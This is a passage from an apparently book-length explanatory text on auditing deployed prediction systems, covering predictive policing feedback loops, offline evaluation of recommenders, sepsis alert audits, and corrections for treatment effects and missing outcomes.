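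Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare the two areas with the most recorded incidents. They estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in one and 2.82 in the other, so patrols assigned in proportion to crime would go to the busier area 56.7% of the time. In the simulation, when the record included only crimes that patrols found and 1% of the balls in the urn disappeared each day, every patrol eventually went to the busier area.

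Crimes that residents report reduce the distortion, because reports come in from both areas every day. If x is the busier area's share of patrols, and reported and discovered crimes count equally, the share settles where

x = (3.69x + 3.69) / (3.69x + 2.82(1 − x) + 3.69 + 2.82).

The solution is 59.9%, only about three points too high. But this result assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, regardless of where the police are. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol instead of the urn, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

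One way to correct crime records for uneven patrols is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to area A and 100 go to area B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in either area. On average, officers record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps each crime with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. That leaves about 9 crimes in each area, which correctly shows equal crime. Dividing each count by the area's share of patrols gives the same balance (90 / 0.9 = 100 and 10 / 0.1 = 100) without discarding data.

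With this filter on its inputs, PredPol's simulated predictions remained noisy but centered on the right ratio. The correction works only if police patrol both areas at least occasionally. It also assumes that patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

### The Geolitica audit

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. Two years later, the news organisation The Markup compared the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there from 25 February to 18 December 2018. Each of the 23,760 predictions named a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet on each side.

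Geolitica argued that patrols deter crime, so a shift without crime in a patrolled box could mean either that the prediction was wrong or that the patrol had prevented the crime. Testing accuracy therefore required records of where officers had been. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), only Plainfield, of 38 police departments, supplied more than a day or so of these records. They showed officers in only 129 of the predicted boxes. Officials said that even these visits were coincidences because the department never used the software to direct patrols, so Plainfield had in effect run the system in silent mode.

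The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the reporters left out the patrolled boxes and enlarged the rest to 600 feet on each side to make the test more lenient. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported the right type of crime in the box during the shift.

| Type of crime | Predictions | Reported crimes | Reported crimes that a prediction matched | Share of predictions that were correct |
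|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | 336 | 34 | under 0.5% |

Including the patrolled boxes made no significant difference. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map".

That seems fair for burglary but harsh for robbery and assault. The crimes were rare, so almost any prediction of a particular box and shift would be wrong. The software used about 360 boxes over 297 days, with four overlapping shifts a day. If the 139 robberies and assaults had been spread evenly over those boxes and shifts, a random choice would have been correct about 0.06% of the time. The robbery and assault predictions were therefore roughly nine times as accurate as chance, and the burglary predictions roughly twice as accurate.

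Chance is a low standard, though. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks, so a map of past crimes would also beat chance. A police chief in Elgin, Illinois, which stopped using the software, wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. The audit didn't compare the software with either a map or officers' predictions, so it can't show whether Geolitica added anything to what the police already knew.

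Reported crime is a reasonable test of whether the software can predict future police reports, which it learns from, but a weaker test of whether it can predict crime. A Bureau of Justice Statistics report found that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police. If the software predicted unreported robberies and assaults as well as reported ones, its true success rate would still be low, at about 1.4% instead of 0.6%.

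A more serious problem is that reporting varies between groups, and White victims are less likely to report crimes than Black or Hispanic victims. Two neighbourhoods with equal crime can therefore have different records, and software that reproduces the difference will pass the accuracy check. Plainfield's reports also didn't show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each crime, so nobody could apply the correction by Ensign and colleagues, which requires separating crimes discovered by officers from the rest. The audit couldn't test the company's claim about deterrence either, because that would take a comparison of similar areas with and without the patrols.

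### What a recommender's log leaves out

A recommender system chooses which articles, films or products to show each visitor. Its log records whether people clicked on what they saw, but not whether they would have clicked on something else. A developer with a new system wants to know how it would have done with the same visitors, without first testing it live.

Suppose a news site has two articles, A and B, and shows one to each visitor. Its current policy shows A to 90% of frequent readers and 10% of occasional readers, choosing at random within those proportions. After 1,000 visits, the log looks like this:

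| Visitor | Article shown | Chance of showing it | Times shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reader | A | 90% | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| Frequent reader | B | 10% | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Occasional reader | A | 10% | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| Occasional reader | B | 90% | 450 | 27 (6%) |

Article B has a higher click rate than article A among both frequent and infrequent readers, but A has the higher rate overall, at 18.4% against 8.4%. This is only because the site mostly showed A to frequent readers, who click more on everything.

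Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to choices that the old policy rarely made. The estimated click rate of a new policy is

(1/n) × Σ m × c / p,

where n is the number of visits, m is 1 if the new policy would have shown the same article and 0 if not, c is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance that the old policy had of showing that article to that visitor. For a policy that always shows B, this gives (15 / 0.1 + 27 / 0.9) / 1,000, or 18%. For one that always shows A, it gives (90 / 0.9 + 2 / 0.1) / 1,000, or 12%. These are the rates the site would get if it showed everyone the same article. Dividing the crimes in each area by its share of patrols works in the same way.

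Replay is a simpler method for a log in which the site chose every article at random with equal chances. *The Use of Bandit Algorithms in Intelligent Interactive Recommender Systems* (2021) describes how the tester runs the new algorithm on each past visit and keeps the visit only if the algorithm picks the article the visitor saw. If the site had chosen between A and B by coin toss, testing a policy that always shows B would keep about 250 visits from each kind of reader, with about 75 clicks from frequent readers and 15 from occasional ones. The estimated click rate would be 90 / 500, or 18% again.

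Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that replay gives unbiased estimates. They also compared replay's estimates with live tests of several algorithms on Yahoo's front page and found the estimates accurate.

Both methods need a log of choices made partly at random. If the site had always shown A to frequent readers, the log would contain nothing about how they respond to B, and p would be zero in the formula. If the site rarely shows B, the estimate is imprecise. With a 10% chance of seeing B, the 30% click rate among frequent readers comes from 50 visits and has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. With a 1% chance, it would come from five visits and have a standard error of about 20 points. The site must also store the probabilities, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

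Replay discards most of the log when there are many articles. With 50 to choose from, only about one visit in 50 matches. A longer log solves this for a fixed policy, but many news recommenders learn as they go, and *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) shows why replay can misjudge them. A news article stays active for between a few hours and two days, and its click rate falls over time. In replay the algorithm learns from only about one visit in 50 during that period, so the news seems to change 50 times as fast as it really does. This favours simple algorithms that need little data. The paper suggests that this may be why a simple algorithm, which ignored differences between readers, won a Yahoo competition that used replay. A longer log doesn't help, since it only adds different articles that stay active just as briefly.

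Many offline tests make no such correction and only check whether a new model ranks highly the items that people clicked in the past. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compared models' test results on sparse data, where most responses are missing, with their results on much more complete data. How well the two sets of results agreed depended strongly on the dataset and the set-up. Reported differences between models may therefore be due as much to the test as to the models.

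The best check on an offline score is a live A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to different versions of a system. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a large A/B test at the German online shop OTTO. A single model served several groups of customers at once, with settings that did well on different offline measures. Some of those measures tracked click rates, purchases after a click and units sold. This is good evidence that offline scores can be useful, but it comes from one shop. Another company would have to repeat the test to find out which measures work for its customers.

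Live tests are impractical to run for every idea. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) notes that they can take weeks and need millions of users to detect small effects. Companies therefore use offline estimates to choose the few systems they test live. The paper proposes using language models to judge which recommendations a user would prefer, but only to improve the offline stage.

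### Random samples and comparison groups

Suppose a tax agency scores 100,000 returns, audits the 5,000 with the highest scores and finds cheating in 2,000 of them. The record shows that 40% of the flagged returns were dishonest, but not how many dishonest returns the score missed. When outcomes are missing in this way, the most direct remedy is to observe a random sample of the unseen cases, which tax agencies can do with random audits.

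If the agency also audits 500 of the other 95,000 returns at random and finds that 25 are dishonest, it can estimate that about 4,750 of the 95,000 are. The score therefore identified roughly 2,000 of 6,750 dishonest returns, or 30%. Allowing for chance, the figure could be anything from about 23% to 40%. The agency could not make this estimate by auditing more high-scoring returns, however many it audited.

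An audit uncovers something already true of the tax return. In other cases, the outcome doesn't exist until someone makes a decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also draws this distinction. An applicant who is refused a loan can neither repay it nor default on it. To learn whether rejected applicants would repay, a bank must lend to some of them at random and accept the losses. A court would have to release defendants it would otherwise jail. That is hard to justify, so researchers look for judges who already differ in how readily they release defendants.

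Choosing at random which cases to observe addresses missing outcomes, but it doesn't help when the prediction has changed the outcome itself, as a sepsis warning can. Even a hospital that records every patient's outcome then needs a comparison group handled without the prediction, like the St. Louis wards whose alerts were not sent. The cases in that group should also be chosen at random.

Some systems cause both problems at once. If taxpayers know that an agency scores their returns, some may become more honest. Random audits would then correctly measure how much cheating remains under the scoring system. To find out how much cheating the system prevents, the agency would have to compare these taxpayers with similar ones who know that it doesn't score their returns.

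## Accuracy audits of deployed systems, and corrections for treatment

Hospitals record deaths and most complications whether or not a system raised an alert, so auditors of hospital systems avoid much of the trouble that missing outcomes cause in audits of bail and loan systems. They have found serious faults in two widely used hospital systems.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems released its sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. The alarm missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, as Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues recount in *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026). Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis (843 of 6,971).

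The auditors also counted the alerts that could have given doctors new information. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into 38 stays for each of these potentially useful alerts.

Epic's own tests had given better results. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the auditors said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the auditor considered imprecise.

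### A score that predicted cost instead of need

The health-care score that predicted costs would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues showed what was wrong with it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, health systems used the score to select patients for a programme of extra care. Those in the top 3% qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th percentile could join if their doctor agreed.

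Black and white patients with the same score had similar later costs, but around the 97th percentile Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses.

Both results can hold if, for example, each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of care a year for a white patient but only $2,000 for a Black patient. A forecast of $10,000 would then be correct for a white patient with four illnesses and for a Black patient with five.

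Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers calculated that without the bias, the figure would have been 46.5%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in records of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of costs and chronic conditions. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes the paper's estimate that one such change reduced the bias by 84%. That estimate comes from a test of a revised score and doesn't measure how many health systems stopped using the old one. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose product it was, demanding that the company show the score was not discriminatory or stop using it.

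Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the original algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want every audit to name the stand-in measures a system uses and the people who chose them. That would at least prompt an auditor to look for a second outcome to check, but the auditor would still need records of it. Obermeyer's team had such records, with data on illness as well as spending.

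### Warnings that arrive after the doctor

Outside tests of the original Epic Sepsis Model have given AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that spread comes from differences between hospitals, but results can vary as widely within one hospital, depending on which predictions the auditor counts.

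The model updates its forecast throughout a patient's stay, and its inputs include antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the patient later meets the formal definition of sepsis. This looks like a successful early warning in the record, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan's academic medical centre, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and gave each stay the highest score the model had produced up to some cut-off. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis. (High lactate in the blood suggests that organs are short of oxygen.)

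| Predictions counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

On the strictest test, 5% of alerts were correct, about the same as picking patients at random. The middle row shows the usual test of a sepsis model, which is too generous because in 85% of sepsis cases the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis.

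Some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from causes other than copying doctors, however. Less information is available early in a stay. Patients with sepsis also had less time to reach a high score, since they typically met the criteria within five hours, while other patients typically stayed for 86 hours. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's use of doctors' orders might therefore explain about 0.06 of its 0.15 drop.

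Treatment prompted by the alerts probably doesn't explain the model's poor results. The 2021 audit excluded stays in which staff could have received an alert, while Kamran and colleagues included them and got almost the same AUC for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. The model also performed poorly in two county emergency departments, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

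### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which health systems can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't simply copy another's setting.

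Wong and colleagues also tested the new version on only the predictions it made before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, and the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Even so, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan audit. The new version was running at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals.

But the four health systems were already sending the new version's alerts to staff, which could have inflated its measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs showed signs of failing. If an alert prompted those orders, the patient could be counted as a case because of the alert, and the prediction would then look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The effect was probably modest, because they found no significant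 change in sepsis rates after the switch and the old version had already been sending alerts. Their definition also excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and these patients may include some of the model's worst misses.

A test in silent mode removes the first of these problems. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. Its AUC was 0.89 under the same definition, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two others, so the choice of definition changed the AUC by up to 0.09.

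Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that the model did not get significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before doctors recognised sepsis. Their results only partly support this. The AUC held up for predictions made before the first blood culture or the first antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 for those made before the first lactate test. The lactate cut-off is demanding because a lactate order was the first sign of treatment in almost half of Kamran's sepsis cases. It may also have changed the mix of patients, since another measure, which depends on how many alerts are correct, rose as the AUC fell. Even 0.75 is far better than the original model's 0.47.

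### When treatment hides the events

Once staff act on the alerts, successful treatment lowers measured accuracy. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect by altering the patient records used to test a published hospital model with an AUC of 0.86. They relabeled some untreated patients with an alert as treated, and of those who had got worse, they changed some to having stayed well. As they made treatment more common and more effective, the AUC fell as low as 0.24, although the model's forecasts had not changed.

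Late warnings raise measured accuracy and successful treatment lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out. A hospital's AUC could therefore stay steady even when both are distorting it.

### Adding back the prevented events

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events treatment prevented and adding them back. For positive predictive value, the correction is

corrected value = P(D | A) − CE / P(A),

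where P(D | A) is the share of patients with an alert who had the bad outcome, P(A) is the share of all patients who had an alert, and CE is the system's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes. CE is negative when the system prevents them. It comes from

CE = e₁t₁ − e₀t₀,

where t₀ and t₁ are the shares of patients who received the treatment before and after the hospital introduced the system, and e₀ and e₁ are the treatment's average effects on those patients.

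Suppose a system issues alerts for 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients. Of the patients with an alert, 150 get worse, as do 90 of the 9,000 without one. The share of patients treated has risen from 4% to 9%, and treatment lowers a treated patient's chance of getting worse by 20 percentage points. CE is then −0.20 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.04, or −0.01, so the system prevented 100 events. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.15 + 0.01 / 0.10, or 25%.

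| Measure | As recorded | With 100 events added back |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 150 / 1,000 = 15% | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |
| Sensitivity | 150 / 240 = 63% | 250 / 340 = 74% |
| Specificity | 8,910 / 9,760 = 91% | 8,910 / 9,660 = 92% |
| Share of patients without an alert who stayed well | 8,910 / 9,000 = 99% | 8,910 / 9,000 = 99% |

The corrected figures describe what would have happened under the hospital's earlier care, when doctors already treated 4% of patients, not what would have happened without treatment.

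Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients. When the system raised the chance of treatment by 0.16, recorded sensitivity was about 40% too low and recorded positive predictive value was about 65% too low. These are relative errors, so a true sensitivity of 80% would be recorded as 48%, and a true predictive value of 25% as about 9%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

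The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't test the method's most doubtful assumption, that doctors base treatment only on what is in the records. The program had a setting for the influence of unrecorded information, but it was zero in every scenario. The simulated treatment was also extremely strong, dividing a typical patient's odds of the bad outcome by about 1,000. A weaker treatment would hide fewer events.

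Ansari and colleagues also apply the formula at many thresholds to rebuild the whole AUC. This is sound at the threshold the hospital uses and at lower ones. At a higher threshold, some patients below the threshold received alerts, and the formula wrongly assigns the events prevented among those patients to the patients above it.

### What an audit can use without correction

The last row of the table doesn't change because we assume the system affects care only through its alerts. If that's right, patients without an alert got the same care they would have had without the system, and the 90 who got worse are real misses. A hospital can track the number of misses without estimating the effect of any treatment. If 180 of the next 9,000 patients without an alert get worse, something has changed, although it could be the patients rather than the model.

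The recorded sensitivity is also a minimum, as long as treatment prompted by alerts does not cause bad outcomes, because adding back prevented events can only raise it. In the example, true sensitivity is between 63% and 92%. The upper limit assumes that all 1,000 patients with an alert would have got worse without treatment (1,000 / 1,090).

This reasoning fails if the absence of an alert changes care. Staff might feel reassured and check a patient less often, or they might shift attention from patients without alerts to those with them. The system would then have caused some of the 90 events, and the audit would count them as ordinary forecasting errors. The reasoning also fails if doctors can see the score, since a low score may influence them as much as an alert.

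### Where the correction can go wrong

The correction depends most on the estimated effect of treatment. An estimate from ordinary hospital records is right only if no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who gets worse. Doctors often treat a patient because of something they don't record, such as how the patient looks. Treated patients are then sicker than they appear in their records, so the treatment seems less effective than it is.

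In the example, suppose the records show a benefit of 10 percentage points when the true benefit is 20. The correction then adds back 50 events instead of 100, and the corrected predictive value is 20% instead of 25%. If the treated patients were so sick that treatment seemed to raise the risk by 5 points, the correction would lower the predictive value to 12.5% when it should raise it. No check of the hospital's own data can rule out errors like these.

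Ansari and colleagues show that if the treatment estimate is wrong by the same amount b before and after deployment, the size of the error in positive predictive value is

b × (t₁ − t₀) / P(A).

The error in the corrected predictive value disappears if the system doesn't change how many patients get treated. The paper's example is transfers to an intensive care unit that is always full, where a new system can change only who gets a bed. But an alert is meant to change how doctors choose patients, so b, the error in the treatment estimate, may well change too. If 5% of patients get a bed both before and after, and b shrinks from 10 points to 4, the corrected predictive value is still off by 3 points.

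The method also ignores when treatment starts. It divides patients only into treated and untreated, but the main purpose of a sepsis alert is to get them treated sooner. In Kamran's data, 94% of sepsis cases already had some sign of treatment. If alerts make treatment earlier but no more common, and the analyst assumes that the effect of treatment is unchanged, CE is zero and the correction adds nothing back, however many patients the earlier treatment saved.

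The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient. It does not yet work for the Epic Sepsis Model, the best-known system that needs such a correction, because that model makes a new prediction every 15 or 20 minutes.

Other changes in the hospital can also lower the number of events among patients without an alert. A new blood test introduced at the same time as the system can do this if it also prompts treatment. Ansari and colleagues therefore use the event rate for such patients from before deployment. That removes the blood test's influence, but it also hides any later rise in the model's misses.

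### Monitoring for change

Other methods look for a change in accuracy without measuring accuracy itself. Feng and colleagues, who compared six monitoring options in simulation, use CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up small deviations until the total passes a threshold. Suppose a hospital expects 90 misses a month, ignores the first five above that each month, and sets the threshold at 40. Monthly counts of 105, 102, 108 and 106 add 10, 7, 13 and 11, for a total of 41, which triggers a warning in the fourth month. None of those counts would look alarming alone, because chance often moves a monthly count of 90 by 10 or more.

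Feng's versions are more elaborate and allow for the effects of treatment. Ansari and colleagues point out that one of them, which monitors calibration, becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more. This is probably because doctors then leave fewer high-risk patients untreated, and those are the patients whose outcomes show whether the forecasts still hold.

Lenert's older proposal, to include treatment in the prediction model, can make forecasts less accurate. Treated patients are usually sicker, so an ordinary model may associate treatment with higher risk. It then raises its forecast when a patient is treated, even though treatment lowers the risk.

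| Method | What the hospital learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM for calibration (Feng) | Whether calibration has changed | Less effective when doctors trust the model |
| CUSUM for predictive values (Feng) | Whether predictive values have changed | Assumes nobody used the treatment before the system arrived |
| Treatment as a model input (Lenert) | The forecast risk, given treatment | Can mistake treatment for a cause of harm |
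| Adding back prevented events (Ansari and colleagues) | An estimate of each accuracy measure | Needs a correct estimate of the treatment's effect |
| Withheld group | Accuracy under care without the system | Some patients go without alerts |

Ansari and colleagues object to a permanent withheld group because patients without alerts may come to harm once the system is part of normal care. The hospital in the example could still use a temporary one to test their correction. If it withheld 400 alerts chosen at random, about 100 of those patients should get worse at the corrected rate of 25%, compared with about 80 at a rate of 20%. The standard error is about two percentage points, so the hospital would have a fair chance of telling the two rates apart. A randomised trial of the treatment could also supply the estimate that the correction needs, provided its patients resemble those the alerts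 identify.

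## Comparisons without random assignment

When nobody has withheld a system's predictions at random, researchers have to find a comparison group in what has already happened. Comparing lenient and strict judges is one way to do this. Four others are more widely useful:

| Comparison | Who represents "without the system" | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Earlier cases at the same place | Nothing else that affects the outcome changed |
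| Early and late adopters | Places that do not have the system yet | Without it, both sets of places would have changed by the same amount |
| Prompt and slow responders | Cases whose alerts staff acted on late or never | Nothing unrecorded affects both the response and the outcome |
| Just above and below a threshold | Cases that narrowly missed an alert or label | Nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold, and nobody can push a case across it |

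Nobody can fully test these assumptions, because they concern what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can only look for signs that they are false.

### Before and after

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego that introduced COMPOSER, a neural network that forecasts sepsis up to four hours ahead. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient with a high score, an alert appears, and the nurse decides whether to tell a doctor. The researchers estimate that the alert reduced deaths among sepsis patients by 17%.

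The recorded death rate fell by much less than 17%. It was 10.3% among 5,065 patients in the 23 months before the alert and 9.5% among 1,152 patients in the five months after, a relative fall of 8% that chance could easily produce. The 17% comes from comparing 9.5% with 11.4%, the death rate that a statistical model predicted for those five months without the alert. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the model's prediction that the death rate would have risen without the alert.

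Some rise was plausible, because the alert ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. The model also adjusted for patients' age, other illnesses and COVID infection, and for how busy the departments were. But its data covered only two earlier winters, the first incomplete, and both fell during the pandemic. If those winters were unusually deadly for other reasons, the model would have predicted too many deaths for the third, making the alert look more effective than it was.

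As with the new Epic sepsis model, the alert may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient, because the definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. Recorded cases rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If some of the extra patients had mild infections that doctors would previously have treated less intensively, counting them would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Consistent with this, deaths among sepsis patients stayed at about 0.75 a day. However, winter infections could explain the extra cases, and the typical patient had the same organ-failure score in both periods, which is evidence against a large increase in mild cases.

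Boussina and colleagues report that the hospitals ran no other quality campaign at the time, and that staff completed the recommended steps of sepsis care for 53.4% of patients, up from 48.3%. The model had predicted almost no change in that figure, so the evidence that the alert changed care is stronger than the evidence from the mortality estimate that it saved lives. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Both hospitals used the alert, so the study had no comparison group from the same months.

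The 2026 study of the Epic Deterioration Index, published in *NEJM AI*, raises similar doubts on a larger scale. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the 11 hospitals, reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients and found 18% lower odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) after adjusting for patients' risk. Before adjustment, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% drop in the odds, so the later patients were probably at somewhat lower risk to begin with. With 18% lower odds, the original death rate would have fallen to about 19.8%.

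Risk adjustment accounts for recorded differences between patients, but not for other changes at the hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review reported that when the group began validating the index in 2023, it was still moving its hospitals to Epic's records software and was due to finish in October 2024. If the "before" patients at some hospitals came soon after that switch, care may have improved because staff got used to the software. The group tried the alerts at its main hospital first, which could have allowed a comparison with the others over the same months. But Rutgers Health describes the rollout to the other ten as rapid, which would leave little time for that comparison.

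### Early and late adopters

Suppose the death rate falls from 10% to 8% at hospitals that adopt a system in January, and from 11% to 10% over the same months at hospitals that are still waiting for it. In a before-and-after study of the adopters, the system would appear to lower the death rate by two percentage points. Subtracting the one-point fall at the waiting hospitals leaves a reduction of one point. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed the death rate equally in both groups, such as a mild flu season or a new treatment guideline.

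*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2020 study by Escobar and colleagues that used the staggered rollout of a risk-alert system across 19 hospitals. At hospitals that had the system, remote nurses reviewed hourly risk scores. Among patients whose scores reached the alert level, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at these hospitals than at those still waiting for the system (95% interval, 10% to 22%).

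The main rival explanation is that early adopters were improving faster anyway, perhaps because they had keener managers. Researchers can check whether the two sets of hospitals were following similar trends before the first adoption, although similar past trends don't guarantee similar future ones. If the hospitals adopt in a randomly assigned order, the study becomes a stepped-wedge trial and this explanation becomes much less likely.

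The comparison group can also be places that never adopt the system. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study that compared general medical wards using the CHARTwatch warning system with specialist wards that had no alerts. Another study followed 94 American nursing homes whose records software had an AI feature and 124 that used the same software without it. Such comparisons are valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the system, even though their patients or owners differ.

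### Prompt and slow responders

TREWS is a sepsis alert that asks a clinician to confirm that the patient may have sepsis. In a 2022 study, Adams and colleagues used it to monitor 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms than when nobody did.

A gap of that size can appear even if prompt confirmation saves no one. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients with clear signs of sepsis die, as do 20% of 1,000 patients with vague signs, and the speed of confirmation makes no difference in either group. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 50% of the vague ones. Mortality is then 19% lower among patients whose cases were promptly confirmed, with 180 deaths in 1,300 patients (13.8%) compared with 120 in the other 700 (17.1%).

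Adams and colleagues guarded against this by adjusting for how patients presented and how sick they were. In the example, comparing clear cases only with other clear cases, and vague cases only with other vague ones, would remove the gap. But the adjustment can't account for factors that weren't recorded. For instance, a crowded ward might be slow to confirm alerts and to do everything else.

It is possible to calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. If it is *a* times as common among patients with a slow response and multiplies the risk of death by *b*, it can make their death rate look higher by a factor of at most

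ab / (a + b − 1).

The TREWS result corresponds to a factor of 1.23. A hidden factor with *a* and *b* both equal to 1.8 could account for all of it. The bias can also make a fast response look less beneficial than it is, if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients.

Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study estimates the benefit of confirming an alert promptly. The main question for a hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS is what would happen without any alerts, and even a perfect adjustment would not answer it.

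The San Diego study makes a similar comparison. Its statistical model estimated that a typical 80-year-old man would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse suspected no infection. Some of that gap must exist because nurses correctly identified the patients with obvious infections.

### Just above and below a threshold

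A regression discontinuity design compares cases on either side of a cut-off. Patients who score just over an alert threshold are nearly the same as patients who score just under it, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert.

Gallo and colleagues used this method at Stanford, on 963 patients with Epic Deterioration Index scores near the threshold. The alert reduced emergencies by 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The patients' measured traits did not jump at the threshold, which makes a hidden difference between patients on either side less likely. But "emergencies" included calls to the hospital's emergency team, and staff decide when to make those. If the alert leads a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient, they may see less need to call the team, even if the patient is no better.

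### The Wisconsin dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which forecasts each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about students and their schools, including test scores, attendance and family income. DEWS labels about 11% of students high-risk, 6% moderate-risk and the rest low-risk. The department advises schools to help high-risk students first, but schools choose the type of help, such as tutoring or counselling.

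In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) first checked accuracy on about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% rated moderate-risk and just under 70% rated high-risk. The AUC was 0.80.

The forecasts therefore ranked students well, but they were too pessimistic, especially for White students. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the forecasts were about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. A school that worked through the list from the lowest forecast up would reach White students before non-White students at equal risk.

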